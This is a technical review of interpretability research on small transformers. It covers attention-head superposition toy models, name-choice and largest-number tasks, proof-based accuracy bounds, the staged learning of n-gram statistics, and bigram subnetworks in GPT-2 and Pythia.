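Jermyn, Olah and Conerly returned to the question in Anthropic's January 2024 *Circuits Updates*, with a model that more closely resembles superposition in neurons. They generated five artificial heads, each with its own OV matrix and random attention patterns, applied them to random vectors and replaced negative numbers in the result with zero. A model with only two heads had to reproduce the output. It received the five attention patterns and learned a matrix that mixed them into two, and the same matrix mixed the five OV matrices.

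A short calculation shows what this mixing does. Let A_f be the attention pattern of artificial head f, W_f its OV matrix, and m_f the pair of numbers that gives its share in each of the two learned heads. The two heads together compute

Σ_{f,g} (m_f · m_g) A_f ⊗ W_g

A perfect copy would need m_f · m_f = 1 for each of the five vectors and m_f · m_g = 0 for every pair. At most two vectors in a plane can be mutually perpendicular, so some interference is unavoidable. If the five vectors were evenly spaced on the unit circle, for instance, each would have a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two.

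When the OV matrices were mostly zeros, the trained model arranged the five heads in a geometric pattern that reminded the researchers of the regular shapes in Anthropic's earlier work on superposition. With dense OV matrices, they usually saw no signs of superposition. This fits the formula, because the unwanted terms affect fewer output entries when W_g is sparse.

This model is given its attention patterns, so it has no QK table to learn and no softmax through which one token could suppress another. It therefore could not have learned the two-head solution of July 2023. The experiment shows that overlapping heads can compress independent heads well, but not that ordinary training produces overlapping heads.

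There is some evidence that attention superposition occurs in larger models. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues decomposed attention in an 18-layer language model into features that could each combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the decomposition usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They say this moderately increased their confidence in attention superposition.

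### An output that depends on two sources

Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe reversed the original problem in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*. They kept the destination token the same and made the output depend on two source tokens at once. Their sequences consist of integers from 0 to 11. In the relevant ones, the last token is 0, exactly two earlier tokens lie between 1 and 4, and all other tokens are noise. Each of the ten possible unordered pairs, including repeats, has its own correct output. For example, a sequence with 1 and 4 continues with 3, and a sequence with two 3s continues with 7.

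A one-layer attention-only model with two heads of width 5 solved the task perfectly. Each head ranked the tokens in a strict order and attended only to the highest-ranked token present. The first head's order was 2, 3, 4, 1, and the second head's was 1, 4, 3, 2. Because one order is the reverse of the other, the two heads together always attended to both tokens.

A head can also use what it is not attending to. Suppose the text contains 3 and 4. The first head attends to 3, which it would not do if there were a 2, so it raises only the outputs for the pairs (3,3), (3,4) and (3,1). The second head attends to 4, which rules out a 1, so it raises only those for (4,4), (3,4) and (4,2). Only the output for (3,4) is raised by both heads. If each head adds 5 to every output it raises, the correct output gets 10 and has a probability of about 0.97.

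Greenspan and Wynroe regarded this as computation in superposition. They also concluded more generally that an OV row can reflect information about the whole text, because if a head attends to one token, the tokens it prefers to that one are absent.

In the comments, a reader pointed out that the task has a much simpler solution with one head. The head attends evenly to the tokens from 1 to 4, and each of them raises the outputs of the four pairs that contain it. With OV entries of 30 for a token's pair with itself and 20 for its other pairs, a text with 3 and 4 gives these logits:

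| Pair | Logit |
|---|---|
| (3,4) | 20 |
| (3,3) and (4,4) | 15 each |
| The other four pairs with a 3 or a 4 | 10 each |
| The remaining pairs | 0 |

The correct output has a probability of 0.99. Since there are always exactly two such tokens, each attention weight is one half, and this head is a plain sum of 16 skip-trigrams. The task therefore doesn't require interaction between the sources. Greenspan and Wynroe themselves noticed that one head could solve the task at a width of 4 or more.

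The reader also objected to the word "superposition", which normally implies that a network has more functions to store than components to store them in, whereas here two heads shared a single function. In the reader's view, Anthropic's first note had made a similar mistake because its authors kept thinking of a one-layer model as a set of skip-trigrams. When a function seems to be spread across several heads, the researchers may not have understood the algorithm yet. One of the post's authors later accepted much of this criticism, but added that two heads of width 1 could also solve the task, and that the interaction between heads did seem necessary in that case.

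### Replacing the heads with gated ones

Mathwin and colleagues (2023), in *Gated Attention Blocks*, tried to separate functions that a model has spread across heads. They trained a second attention layer with twice as many heads to reproduce the outputs of the first. Each head in the new layer has a gate between 0 and 1 for each pair of destination and source positions, and the gate multiplies the attention weight. A penalty discourages several heads from opening their gates for the same pair. It raises each gate value to the power 0.6 and sums the results, so two half-open gates receive a larger penalty (1.32) than one fully open gate (1).

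The researchers tested the method on skip-trigrams with a shared source. A model with four heads had learned five of them. Four depended on one head each, meaning the model still ranked the right token first when they removed any or all of the other heads. The fifth depended on all four heads. In the gated layer, with eight heads, every skip-trigram depended on a single head. The method also worked on two smaller models.

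This result is weaker than it sounds. With eight heads for five skip-trigrams, the new layer can give each skip-trigram its own head, which attends to the shared source from only one destination. Mathwin and colleagues did not compare it with an ordinary eight-head layer, so the extra heads might have been enough without the gates. They also did not study whether the two layers work the same way internally. If the original model predicts by cancellation, as in July 2023, the replacement gives the same answers by a different algorithm. Many of its heads seemed to do nothing, and nobody had tested the method on tasks with two sources like Greenspan and Wynroe's.

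*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) suggests that the computation in some models has no natural division into heads. It studies transformers trained on sequences generated jointly by several independent hidden processes. The models represent each process in a separate set of directions in the residual stream, but a head need not specialise in one process. The task determines only the heads' total contribution for each process, which can be split among them in many ways. The resulting split depends on the processes, the number of heads and the course of training.

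### Choosing between two names

Indirect object identification is a standard test case in interpretability research. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 Small does this with a chain of several kinds of heads in different layers. Adhikari's three-name sequences are a reduced version of this task, with a marker at the start and another at the end, where the model answers. There are two templates:

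- John, Mary, Mary → John
- John, Mary, John → Mary

With six names, this allows 60 sequences. The model's vectors had eight dimensions, divided among its heads, so the one-head and two-head models had the same number of parameters. A model with no layers gave each name a probability of about one sixth. The one-head model gave each of the two names in the text a probability of about one half, and the two-head model gave the right answer every time.

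It is easy to see why one head gets stuck if it treats all names alike. Let α₁, α₂ and α₃ be its attention to the three names, and let v be the amount by which full attention to a name raises that name's logit relative to the others. After "John, Mary, Mary", John gets α₁v and Mary gets (α₂ + α₃)v. To beat the names that are not in the text, the right answer needs a positive v. The two templates then require

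α₁ > α₂ + α₃ and α₂ > α₁ + α₃

Adding these gives 0 > 2α₃, which is impossible because attention weights can't be negative. The head does best by attending equally to the first two names and not at all to the third, which leaves the first two tied, and the trained model did roughly this.

Skip-trigrams that ignore position fail for a related reason. Each occurrence of a name adds the same value v to its score, so the name that occurs twice gets 2v and the right answer gets only v. The repeated name scores highest if v is positive, and names that are not in the text score higher than both if v is negative. Giving each name its own entries does not help, because averaging the required inequalities over all names leads to the same contradiction.

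The two-head model has what Adhikari calls an additive and a contrastive head. The first is the positional copying head, which raises the first two names. The second raises the right name and lowers the wrong one. With a strength of 3 for each effect, the logits after "John, Mary, Mary" would be:

| | John | Mary | Each other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Second head | 3 | −3 | 0 |
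| Sum | 6 | 0 | 0 |

John then has a probability of 0.99. Adhikari found each head's role by projecting its output onto the sum and the difference of the two names' vectors. The roles were not fully separate, because the second head's output also had a component in the direction of the sum.

According to Adhikari, the second head attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two is not repeated. However, a head in a one-layer model cannot detect the repetition when it computes its scores, because its score for each of the first two names depends only on that name and its position. For any given pair of names, the ratio of its attention to the first name to its attention to the second must therefore be the same in both templates.

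A fixed preference for some names over others could produce the reported pattern in an average over many texts. Suppose the head attends to the preferred name in each pair, and to the later copy if that name appears twice. In "John, Mary, Mary", it attends to the first position if John is the preferred name and to the third if Mary is. In "John, Mary, John", it attends to the second position if Mary is the preferred name and to the third if John is. In an average over all pairs of names, the head would seem to attend to the unrepeated name and the last name. This resembles the orders of preference in Greenspan and Wynroe's model.

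When Adhikari trained the same model without position vectors, it reached only about 70% accuracy, and its two heads had similar attention patterns instead of separate roles.

Adhikari suggests that the circuits in large models may be more complicated than a task requires because those models must learn many tasks at once. Another possible reason is that names can appear anywhere in ordinary text, so fixed positions help little. Adhikari did not test other sentence structures or lengths. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so the perfect score doesn't show that the model could handle a combination of names it had not seen.

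### Finding the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used the tables of a one-layer model to prove how accurate it is. They trained 151 attention-only models, differing only in random seed, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one head, and its vectors and head were both 32 numbers wide. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

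All of them attend most to the largest number and copy it, like the largest-number models in the LessWrong tutorial. The attention score hardly depends on the current token and rises by about 1.24 from each number to the next, so 50 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 49. In the OV table, each number raises its own logit by about 22 more than it raises the average other logit. For the input 20, 47, 49 and 50, the attention is 0.76 to 50 and 0.22 to 49, so the logit for 50 is about 12 higher than the logit for 49.

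The hardest inputs have three copies of the number just below the largest. With 49, 49, 49 and 50, the three 49s together get 0.47 of the attention and 50 gets 0.53, so the lead of 50 shrinks to about 1.5. If 50 got less than 3 times the attention of each 49, instead of 3.4 times, the head would copy the wrong number. When the lead is this small, small terms such as the direct path could also change the answer.

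The numbers come from inspecting the tables, but so far the explanation of why the model works is only plausible. To turn it into a guarantee, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that calculate a lower bound on a model's accuracy from its weights. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in this calculation. A proof that uses no understanding of how the model works runs it on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations.

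### Proofs from the tables

A much shorter proof uses the fact that a single head has only one softmax denominator. Multiplying by it turns the comparison between two output tokens into a sum with one term per input number, as in the skip-trigram ensemble that copies a head's top prediction. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and the other two are 47 and 49. For any wrong answer, 50's lead in this sum is

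C + f(47) + f(49)

where C collects the terms for 50 and 20. This is the average of C + 2f(47) and C + 2f(49), the leads when one of the other numbers occurs twice. If the model is right in both of those cases, it must also be right in the mixed one. The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. It assumes the worst possible order for each, which costs little because position hardly matters in these models.

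Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. To make proofs even shorter, they assumed the worst case for each part of the model separately instead of checking every combination of three numbers. For example, the program can find the most harmful effect the direct path has after any token and use it in every case. The resulting guarantee is valid but pessimistic, because the worst cases of different parts may never occur together.

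They could recover some of the loss by separating averages from deviations. If two parts of a model contribute 0 and 10 in one case, and 10 and 0 in another, the total is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives 0. When the second part depends mostly on something the first part also depends on, the program can add the second part's average to the first part and take the worst case only over the deviations from that average. The table gives the average results for some of the 102 strategies they tried.

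| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic proof | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Separate worst cases, with averages | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Separate worst cases, without averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplified QK table, with averages | 2²² (4 million) | 67.5% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than running every input, and its guarantee is lower by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by 25 points. The first shortening relies only on the exact algebra of the tables and on position being unimportant. The later ones rely on simplified descriptions of the tables' contents, which are only approximately true.

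One such simplification treats the QK table as having rank one, so that the score depends only on the size of the number attended to. This is nearly correct, since the table's largest singular value is about 620 times the second largest. Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for models whose QK table was closer to rank one. Gross and colleagues take this as evidence that a more faithful interpretation gives a tighter bound.

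The method also works for longer inputs. For a model trained to find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far more than training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof ran in under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%. The true accuracy, estimated by sampling, was about 99.5%.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a test for any explanation of a network's mechanism. A tight bound shows the explanation is accurate, and a short proof shows it is simple. This test is stricter than listing striking table entries because the guarantee covers every input, including those where the explanation fails.

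Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to bound the OV table without multiplying it out in full, apparently because they did not understand how it copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions. Their guarantee also became useless when they simplified each of the matrices behind the QK table separately. Each error was small, but the worst possible combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They expect a similar problem in deeper networks, where errors can build up from layer to layer.

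Applying the same approach to a language model would raise further problems. The argument behind the cubic proof needs a single denominator, but a layer with 12 heads has 12, one for each head. The task of finding the largest number also defines the correct output for every input. Ordinary text has no rule that determines the next token, so a proof would have to use a fixed collection of texts or a formal model of the language.

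## The order in which models learn these statistics

At the start of training, a language model gives every token about the same probability. It first learns how common each token is, then which tokens tend to follow which, and only later how to make good use of longer stretches of text. Researchers have observed this order in many kinds of model, and the first steps of gradient descent explain part of it.

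### From token frequencies to longer n-grams

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained two transformers (GPT-2 and BERT) and two LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. At about 200 points during training, they compared the models' predictions with the token frequencies, or unigram distribution, and with a bigram table. In all four models, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unigram distribution fell and then rose. The divergence from the bigram table did the same but reached its lowest point later.

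The two comparisons overlap because a token that is common overall is also common after many other tokens. A model that knows only token frequencies therefore already partly resembles the bigram table. For left-to-right prediction, the unigram and bigram distributions differed by an average of 3.86 bits. Chang and Bergen attribute most of the initial fall in bigram divergence to this overlap. They attribute the further fall, after the models began to move away from the unigram distribution, to bigram learning. The unigram stage can make some predictions worse. For "lollipop", an LSTM moved towards the word's overall frequency, which is lower than the probability random guessing would have given it.

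A good model eventually has to move away from the bigram table. If its predictions match the true next-token frequencies given the current token and some earlier ones, the average divergence from its predictions to the bigram table equals the amount by which its loss is lower than the table's. The later rise in divergence is therefore expected, but why models approach the table first still needs explaining.

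Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, extended the comparison to 5-grams. They trained five GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters each and recorded the surprisal (loss in bits) of each of a million tokens. The correlation between the models' surprisals and unigram surprisals peaked at around step 1,000 of a million. The correlations with 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram surprisals peaked later, in that order.

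After 100 training steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained "of the first", and after 10,000 they usually wrote coherent sentences. The phrase "of the first" reflects bigram statistics, although the models were most similar to the unigram model at about the same time. The unigram and bigram stages evidently overlap, with the continuations of very common tokens among the first bigrams to appear.

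*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) compared a small GPT-2 with simpler models by correlating their scores on a grammar test. The test has 67 types of sentence pair, such as "Galileo had talked to Bell" and "This car had talked to Bell", and a model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Early in training, GPT-2 was most similar to models that ignore word order. Later it became more similar to a bigram model than to other n-gram models, and then this similarity declined too. Its accuracy on a few types fell during training. Some of these can be solved with a simple rule, such as always preferring "she" to "herself", which a model stops following when it starts to use more of the sentence.

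*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) is the largest comparison. It covers 1,418 checkpoints, including transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and small models of two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. All showed the same succession from unigrams to 5-grams, and larger models moved further away from the short n-grams. Michaelov and colleagues also predicted each model's log-probabilities from a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context. Together these explained up to 98% of the variance when word frequency had the most influence, and at least half at every point after the earliest steps. This analysis covers only the probability of the word that actually occurred, so a model could match these predictions while distributing the remaining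 probability quite differently.

### Why common patterns come first

A short calculation suggests one reason for the order. Suppose a model consists of a bigram table T and a bias β(c) for each output token, which is the same in every context. In GPT-2, the bias of the final layer normalisation has this effect. At first every token has probability 1/V, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the two parts by

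Δβ(c) = η [P(c) − 1/V]

ΔT(a→c) = η f(a) [P(c | a) − 1/V]

Every position contributes to the bias, but only positions where the current token is *a* contribute to *a*'s row of the table. If *a* makes up one thousandth of the text, its row changes about a thousand times more slowly for a difference of the same size. Longer contexts are rarer still. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because optimisers such as Adam rescale the steps for each parameter, which reduces the advantage of common patterns.

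### Early weights in closed form

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) did a similar calculation for attention-only transformers with any fixed number of layers. The models' vectors have a dimension for each token in the vocabulary, so no rank limit applies. Each layer has one attention matrix, W_QK, and one value matrix, W_V. A single output matrix, W_O, produces the logits and therefore also serves as the direct path.

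If all weights start at zero, the matrices begin to learn one after another:

1. The first step changes only the output matrix. The gradient for the value matrix contains the output matrix as a factor, and the gradient for the attention matrix contains both of the others, so these two gradients are zero.
2. At the second step, the output matrix is no longer zero and the value matrix starts to change.
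3. At the third step, the attention matrix starts to change as well.

Im and colleagues expand the gradients and keep only the largest term for each matrix. After many small steps with a combined length τ (the number of steps times the learning rate), the weights are approximately

W_O ≈ τ B

W_V ≈ (τ²/2) Φᵀ Bᵀ

W_QK ≈ (τ⁴/8) Q

For τ = 0.1, the three factors are 0.1, 0.005 and 0.0000125. The same formulas apply to every layer and still hold if the weights start from very small random values. The matrices B, Φ and Q depend only on the training text and can be built from three maps. The examples come from TinyStories.

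| Map | Which entries are large | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram map, B(a, c) | c often comes directly after a | "red": "ball", "car", "dress" |
| Interchangeability map, S(c, c′) | the same tokens tend to precede c and c′ | "happy": "sad", "excited", "scared" |
| Context map, Φ(c, a) | a often occurs somewhere before c | "fish": "pond", "lake", "boat" |

The bigram map is the same expression as in the calculation above:

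B(a, c) = f(a) [P(c | a) − 1/V]

The interchangeability map compares two columns of it:

S(c, c′) = Σ_a B(a, c) B(a, c′)

For the context map, Im and colleagues take every position where *c* occurs and calculate the share of earlier tokens that are *a*. They average these shares over the training data and subtract a constant for each *a*.

The bigram map alone shapes the output matrix, so the direct path starts out as a frequency-weighted bigram table. The value matrix combines the context and bigram maps. Multiplying it by the output matrix gives the OV table, which is proportional to Φᵀ S. Attending to "pond" therefore raises the logits of "fish", which often comes later in stories about ponds, and of words that can replace "fish". The context words for "fish" include "fish" itself, since words tend to recur within a story. The early OV table should therefore contain some copying, although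 Im and colleagues did not test for it.

The attention matrix uses all three maps. At each position in the training text, with current token b and next token c, every earlier token a gets a score for how much attending to it would raise the logit of c. Subtracting the average score of the earlier tokens from each score, then adding up the results for each pair of a and b, gives Q. The entry for "piano" and "the" is a sum over all the skip-trigrams "piano … the c" in the text, and it is high if "piano" usually helps to predict the token after "the". The same calculation for distances instead of tokens gives the early position weights.

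### How well the formulas fit

For three layers, texts of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005, the proof guarantees the approximation for only five steps. When Im and colleagues trained such a model on TinyStories for about 3,200 steps, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words, the cosine similarity between the formulas and the trained weights stayed at or above 0.998. With a learning rate ten times as high, it was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the data and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for random guessing, to 5.35.

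They then removed the predicted component from one matrix at a time in the model with the higher learning rate:

| Component removed from | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.35 |
| Attention matrix of one layer | 5.35 to 5.36 |
| Value matrix of one layer | 6.19 to 6.53 |
| Output matrix | 8.29 |

Removing the bigram component of the output matrix made the model do worse than random guessing, while removing the attention component made almost no difference. The formula gives the right direction for the attention weights, but at this stage they hardly influence the predictions.

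The evidence from a real language model, Pythia-1.4B, is less direct. The model has MLP layers and many heads, and its vectors have far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens, so Im and colleagues could not compare its weights with the formulas entry by entry. Instead, they compared which tokens had similar representations. The agreement was strong early in training in nearly all layers, but not in the first layer's attention weights. It later weakened, starting in the earlier layers.

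### Bigrams in the weights and bigrams in the context

The bigram statistics discussed so far are stored in the weights and are the same for every text. A model can also count bigrams within its context. If an unfamiliar name has followed "Captain" three times in a story, the model can predict it after the next "Captain", even if the pair never occurred in training.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, designed a task in which only this second kind of bigram is useful. Each training text is a random sequence of two or three symbols, with its own randomly drawn table of transition probabilities. Averaged over all texts, every symbol is equally likely to follow every other, so a stored bigram table can do no better than guessing. The best prediction uses counts from the current text. If symbol i has occurred N_i times before another symbol,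 c_ij of them before j, and there are k symbols, the estimate is

P(j | i) = (c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

Suppose there are three symbols, 1, 2 and 3, and symbol 2 has been followed by symbol 1 three times, by symbol 3 once and never by itself. The probabilities for the symbol after the next 2 are then 4/7 for symbol 1, 2/7 for symbol 3 and 1/7 for symbol 2.

Two-layer attention-only models learned to predict the next symbol in stages. They first gave all symbols the same probability. They then predicted each symbol according to how often it had occurred in the text so far, and after a long plateau they switched quite suddenly to counting bigrams. By the end, their attention patterns matched the two-layer solution to the induction task, except that the second layer averaged over all earlier matches instead of using only the most recent.

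A one-layer model never switched to predicting from what had followed the current symbol earlier in the text. One layer is enough for the intermediate stage, predicting from how often each symbol appears, because a copying head that attends evenly to the whole text reproduces those frequencies. To count what followed the current symbol, a one-layer model would have to overcome the same obstacle as in the induction task.

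Both kinds of bigram are useful in ordinary text. Edelman and colleagues contrast their task with an earlier one by Bietti and colleagues, in which all texts share one bigram table, except that certain trigger tokens have a successor that is fixed within each text but differs between texts. Michaelov and colleagues cite this and later research as evidence that a model learns the n-grams of its training data before it develops heads that count n-grams in the context.

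### Plateaus at shorter n-grams

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, studied why training stalls at such intermediate solutions. In their main experiment, each text was generated from its own table of trigram probabilities over five tokens. The model was a simplified two-layer transformer with two heads in the first layer. At first, both heads attended evenly to all earlier tokens. On the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, and the model predicted like a bigram counter. One head then shifted its attention to the token two places back, and the loss dropped to that of a trigram counter.

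Varre and colleagues explain the order of learning by showing that the gradient almost disappears at each shorter n-gram solution. Suppose that in one text, 1 follows "0 2" 90% of the time and "3 2" 10% of the time, and both contexts are equally common. A bigram counter gives 1 a probability of 50% after every 2. This is 40 points too low in one context and 40 points too high in the other, and a small change that affects both contexts equally doesn't improve the average loss. For the model to tell the contexts apart, a first-layer head has to fetch the earlier token and the second layer has to compare it with earlier parts of the text. In the solution that Varre and colleagues analyse, the weights for both operations are zero, and changing only one of them has no effect. In the analysis by Im and colleagues, the attention matrix has a zero gradient at the start for the same kind of reason.

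The result is exact only in the limit of infinitely long texts and infinitely large weights. It explains why a model would stay at a bigram solution after reaching it, but not why the model reaches that solution first. For this task, the token two places back is as informative as the previous one, and under some assumptions a solution that uses only the token two places back is also nearly stationary.

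Edelman and colleagues found that learning to use symbol frequencies can delay a model in learning to count bigrams. When they changed the training data so that symbol frequencies carried little information, the models learned to count bigrams faster, even when tested on the original kind of data. The frequency stage therefore doesn't seem to help the models reach the bigram solution in this task.

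### Stages in small language models

Two studies tracked two-layer attention-only models as they trained on ordinary text. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) reports that the model learned bigram statistics in the first 900 steps, then common longer n-grams until step 6,500. During this second stage, its position vectors, which a bigram table does not need, became necessary for good predictions. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes the second stage as learning both n-grams and skip n-grams. Heads that attend to the previous token developed next, followed by induction heads.

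Two 2026 papers on simplified transformers also find that attention tends to learn late. *Focus and Dilution* reports that on data from Markov chains, the outer layers changed first while the attention weights stayed almost constant, and then the attention weights grew while the outer layers barely changed. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, attention lagged behind the output layer early in training on every task tested, including one with in-context bigrams. When the attention weights were trained first on the bigram task, they ended up almost useless, and training the output layer afterwards could not make up for it.

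*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) points out that n-gram data lack the hierarchical structure of natural language. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, used artificial grammars that have this structure. GPT-2-style models had to predict the last token of each sentence. They relied first on bigrams and trigrams, using only a few early layers, and later on the grammar's higher levels, using more of the network. The loss plateaued at values that Parley could calculate from the grammar. These models had MLP layers, so the results are only limited evidence about which stages attention alone could reach.

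### What timing says about the finished model

LSTMs, Mamba and RWKV go through the same stages in the same order, although they have no attention heads of the kind described here, so the order must come largely from the text and the training objective. A bigram stage in a transformer shows that the model has learned bigram statistics, but not whether it stores them in the direct path, an attention head or an MLP layer. Chang, Tu and Bergen likewise warn that a model can assign a token the same surprisal at two points in training for different reasons, for example because the token is common or because the context makes it likely.

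A model's mechanism can also change before its behaviour does. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy* found that the heads that later formed induction circuits began reading from and writing to the same parts of the residual stream before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. The point in training when an ability appears is therefore only the latest point at which its mechanism could have started to form.

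A model that has moved away from bigram predictions may still contain the bigram table and add corrections to it, or it may have replaced the table. Either would lower the correlation between its predictions and bigram probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues found that models continued to overestimate common words relative to their 5-gram probabilities late in training, which suggests that some early statistics survive. Tests that remove or isolate parts of the network at different checkpoints provide stronger evidence, showing that bigram subnetworks persist throughout pretraining.

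## Bigram subnetworks inside deep language models

Deep language models stop predicting like bigram tables early in training, but a small part of the finished model can still make bigram predictions. In *Bigram Subnetworks* (NeurIPS 2025), Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen searched GPT-2 and Pythia models for sets of weights that reproduce bigram predictions when all the other weights in the layers are set to zero. They found such sets in all eight models they tried, the largest with about a billion parameters.

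Researchers looked for bigram subnetworks as a base for studying more complicated circuits. They usually test a circuit by removing it from the full model. This shows whether the model needs the circuit, but not whether the circuit can do its job alone, because other parts may prepare its inputs. With a working bigram predictor, researchers could instead add a circuit, such as the heads that perform induction, and see how the predictions change. Bigram prediction suits this because it is simple and defines an answer for every possible input.

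### Training a mask instead of the weights

Chang and Bergen used a method called continuous sparsification, which leaves the model's weights frozen and trains a mask over them. Each weight w gets its own trainable number m, and the masked model replaces w with

w × σ(m/τ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Every m starts at 0, so the masked model initially uses half of each weight. The temperature τ shrinks by a factor of 1.001 at every step, which gradually pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1. If τ starts at 1, for example, m = 0.02 gives a mask value of 0.505. After 5,000 steps, τ is about 1/148 and the same m gives 0.95. Training ends when nearly all mask values are close to 0 or 1, usually after 5,000 to 10,000 steps. Each weight is then either in the subnetwork or out of it.

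The loss has two parts:

loss = −Σ_b P(b | a) log p(b | context) + λ × (average mask value)

Here, a is the current token and p is the masked model's prediction. The first part of the loss is the cross-entropy with the bigram distribution. Since the target depends only on a, the masked model has to ignore the rest of the context. The second part penalises every weight that the mask keeps. With λ = 100, keeping 1% of the weights adds 1 to the loss. Chang and Bergen tried eight values of λ from 0 to 1,000. Without the penalty, most subnetworks kept about half of the weights, because most weights made little difference.

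The mask does not cover the embedding, unembedding or layer normalisation, so these keep their trained values. In Pythia 1B, the mask covers 805 million weights, and the embedding and unembedding hold roughly another 200 million. A subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights the mask covers therefore still relies on about a fifth of the model's parameters.

### How well the subnetworks match bigram statistics

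To measure the match, Chang and Bergen calculated the surprisal of each actual next token under the subnetwork and under the bigram table, then computed the correlation r between the two. The best subnetwork for each model reached between 0.961 and 0.987, while the full models were between 0.58 and 0.74. For their later analyses they chose much sparser subnetworks whose correlations were within 0.04 of those found without a penalty:

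| Model | Full model | Best subnetwork | Sparse subnetwork | Weights in the sparse subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.953 | 7.2 million (8.5%) |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 | 0.959 | 1.4 million (0.17%) |
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 0.979 | 0.952 | 0.9 million (1.1%) |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.986 | 0.946 | 0.7 million (0.10%) |

A correlation of 0.959 means that a straight-line fit to the bigram surprisals accounts for 92% of the variance in the subnetwork's surprisals. This is a close match, but a constant shift in surprisal doesn't affect correlation. If a subnetwork gave every actual next token half the probability that the bigram table gives it, all surprisals would rise by one bit and r would still be 1. Chang and Bergen report that cross-entropy, which would detect such an error, gave similar patterns.

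Text sampled from the subnetworks also resembles the output of a bigram model. Given the opening "This is a sentence that", the GPT-2 large subnetwork continued with "the best way to be the best to the same time". Each word plausibly follows the one before it, but the sentence makes no sense as a whole.

In every model, the correlation levelled off at roughly 10 million active weights. That is 12% of the masked weights in Pythia 160M but only 1.2% in Pythia 1B. This count includes only the weights inside the layers. Larger models also have wider embeddings, so the total number of parameters involved grows with model size.

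The plateau at 10 million weights is where an already high correlation stops rising noticeably, which doesn't mean that 10 million weights are enough to learn English bigrams completely. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained two-layer transformers on text sampled from a bigram table with about 33 million distinct pairs. The results closely followed power laws, which imply diminishing returns from larger models but no size at which improvement suddenly stops.

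### Where the weights are

At every stage of training, the first MLP layer contained more of the subnetwork than any other layer. Early in training, nearly all of the rest was in other MLP layers. By the end, the subnetwork of Pythia 1B had spread out more, with 82.1% of its weights in MLP layers and 17.9% in attention layers. An even spread would put 67% in MLP layers, which is their share of the masked weights.

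The subnetwork had more of its weights in the attention value and output matrices (11.6%) than in the query and key matrices (6.3%). Chang and Bergen find this natural, since predicting bigrams doesn't require information from earlier tokens. But removing all of a head's query and key weights would make its attention scores independent of the tokens, so the head would average values from across the text rather than attend only to the current token. Some query and key weights may therefore be useful because they keep attention on the current token.

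The subnetworks persist after the whole model stops resembling a bigram table. Chang and Bergen searched for them at 16 checkpoints of Pythia 1B and fitted a curve at each one to estimate how high a correlation a given number of weights could reach. With 500,000 weights, the estimate peaked at 0.949 at step 4,000 and was 0.919 at the end of training, step 143,000. The peak came more than 2,000 steps after the full model was closest to the bigram table, so the model seems to have kept learning bigrams after its own predictions had begun to use more context. Chang and Bergen suggest that the estimate later declined because the model partly reuses the same weights for more nuanced predictions, which makes the bigram information harder to extract with a small mask.

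### From the current token to the next

The vector that enters the first layer identifies the current token, and the vector that leaves the last layer is used to predict the next one. For models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, *Representational Capacity* describes this as a move from an input space to an output space. Chang and Bergen measured where in the model this move happens.

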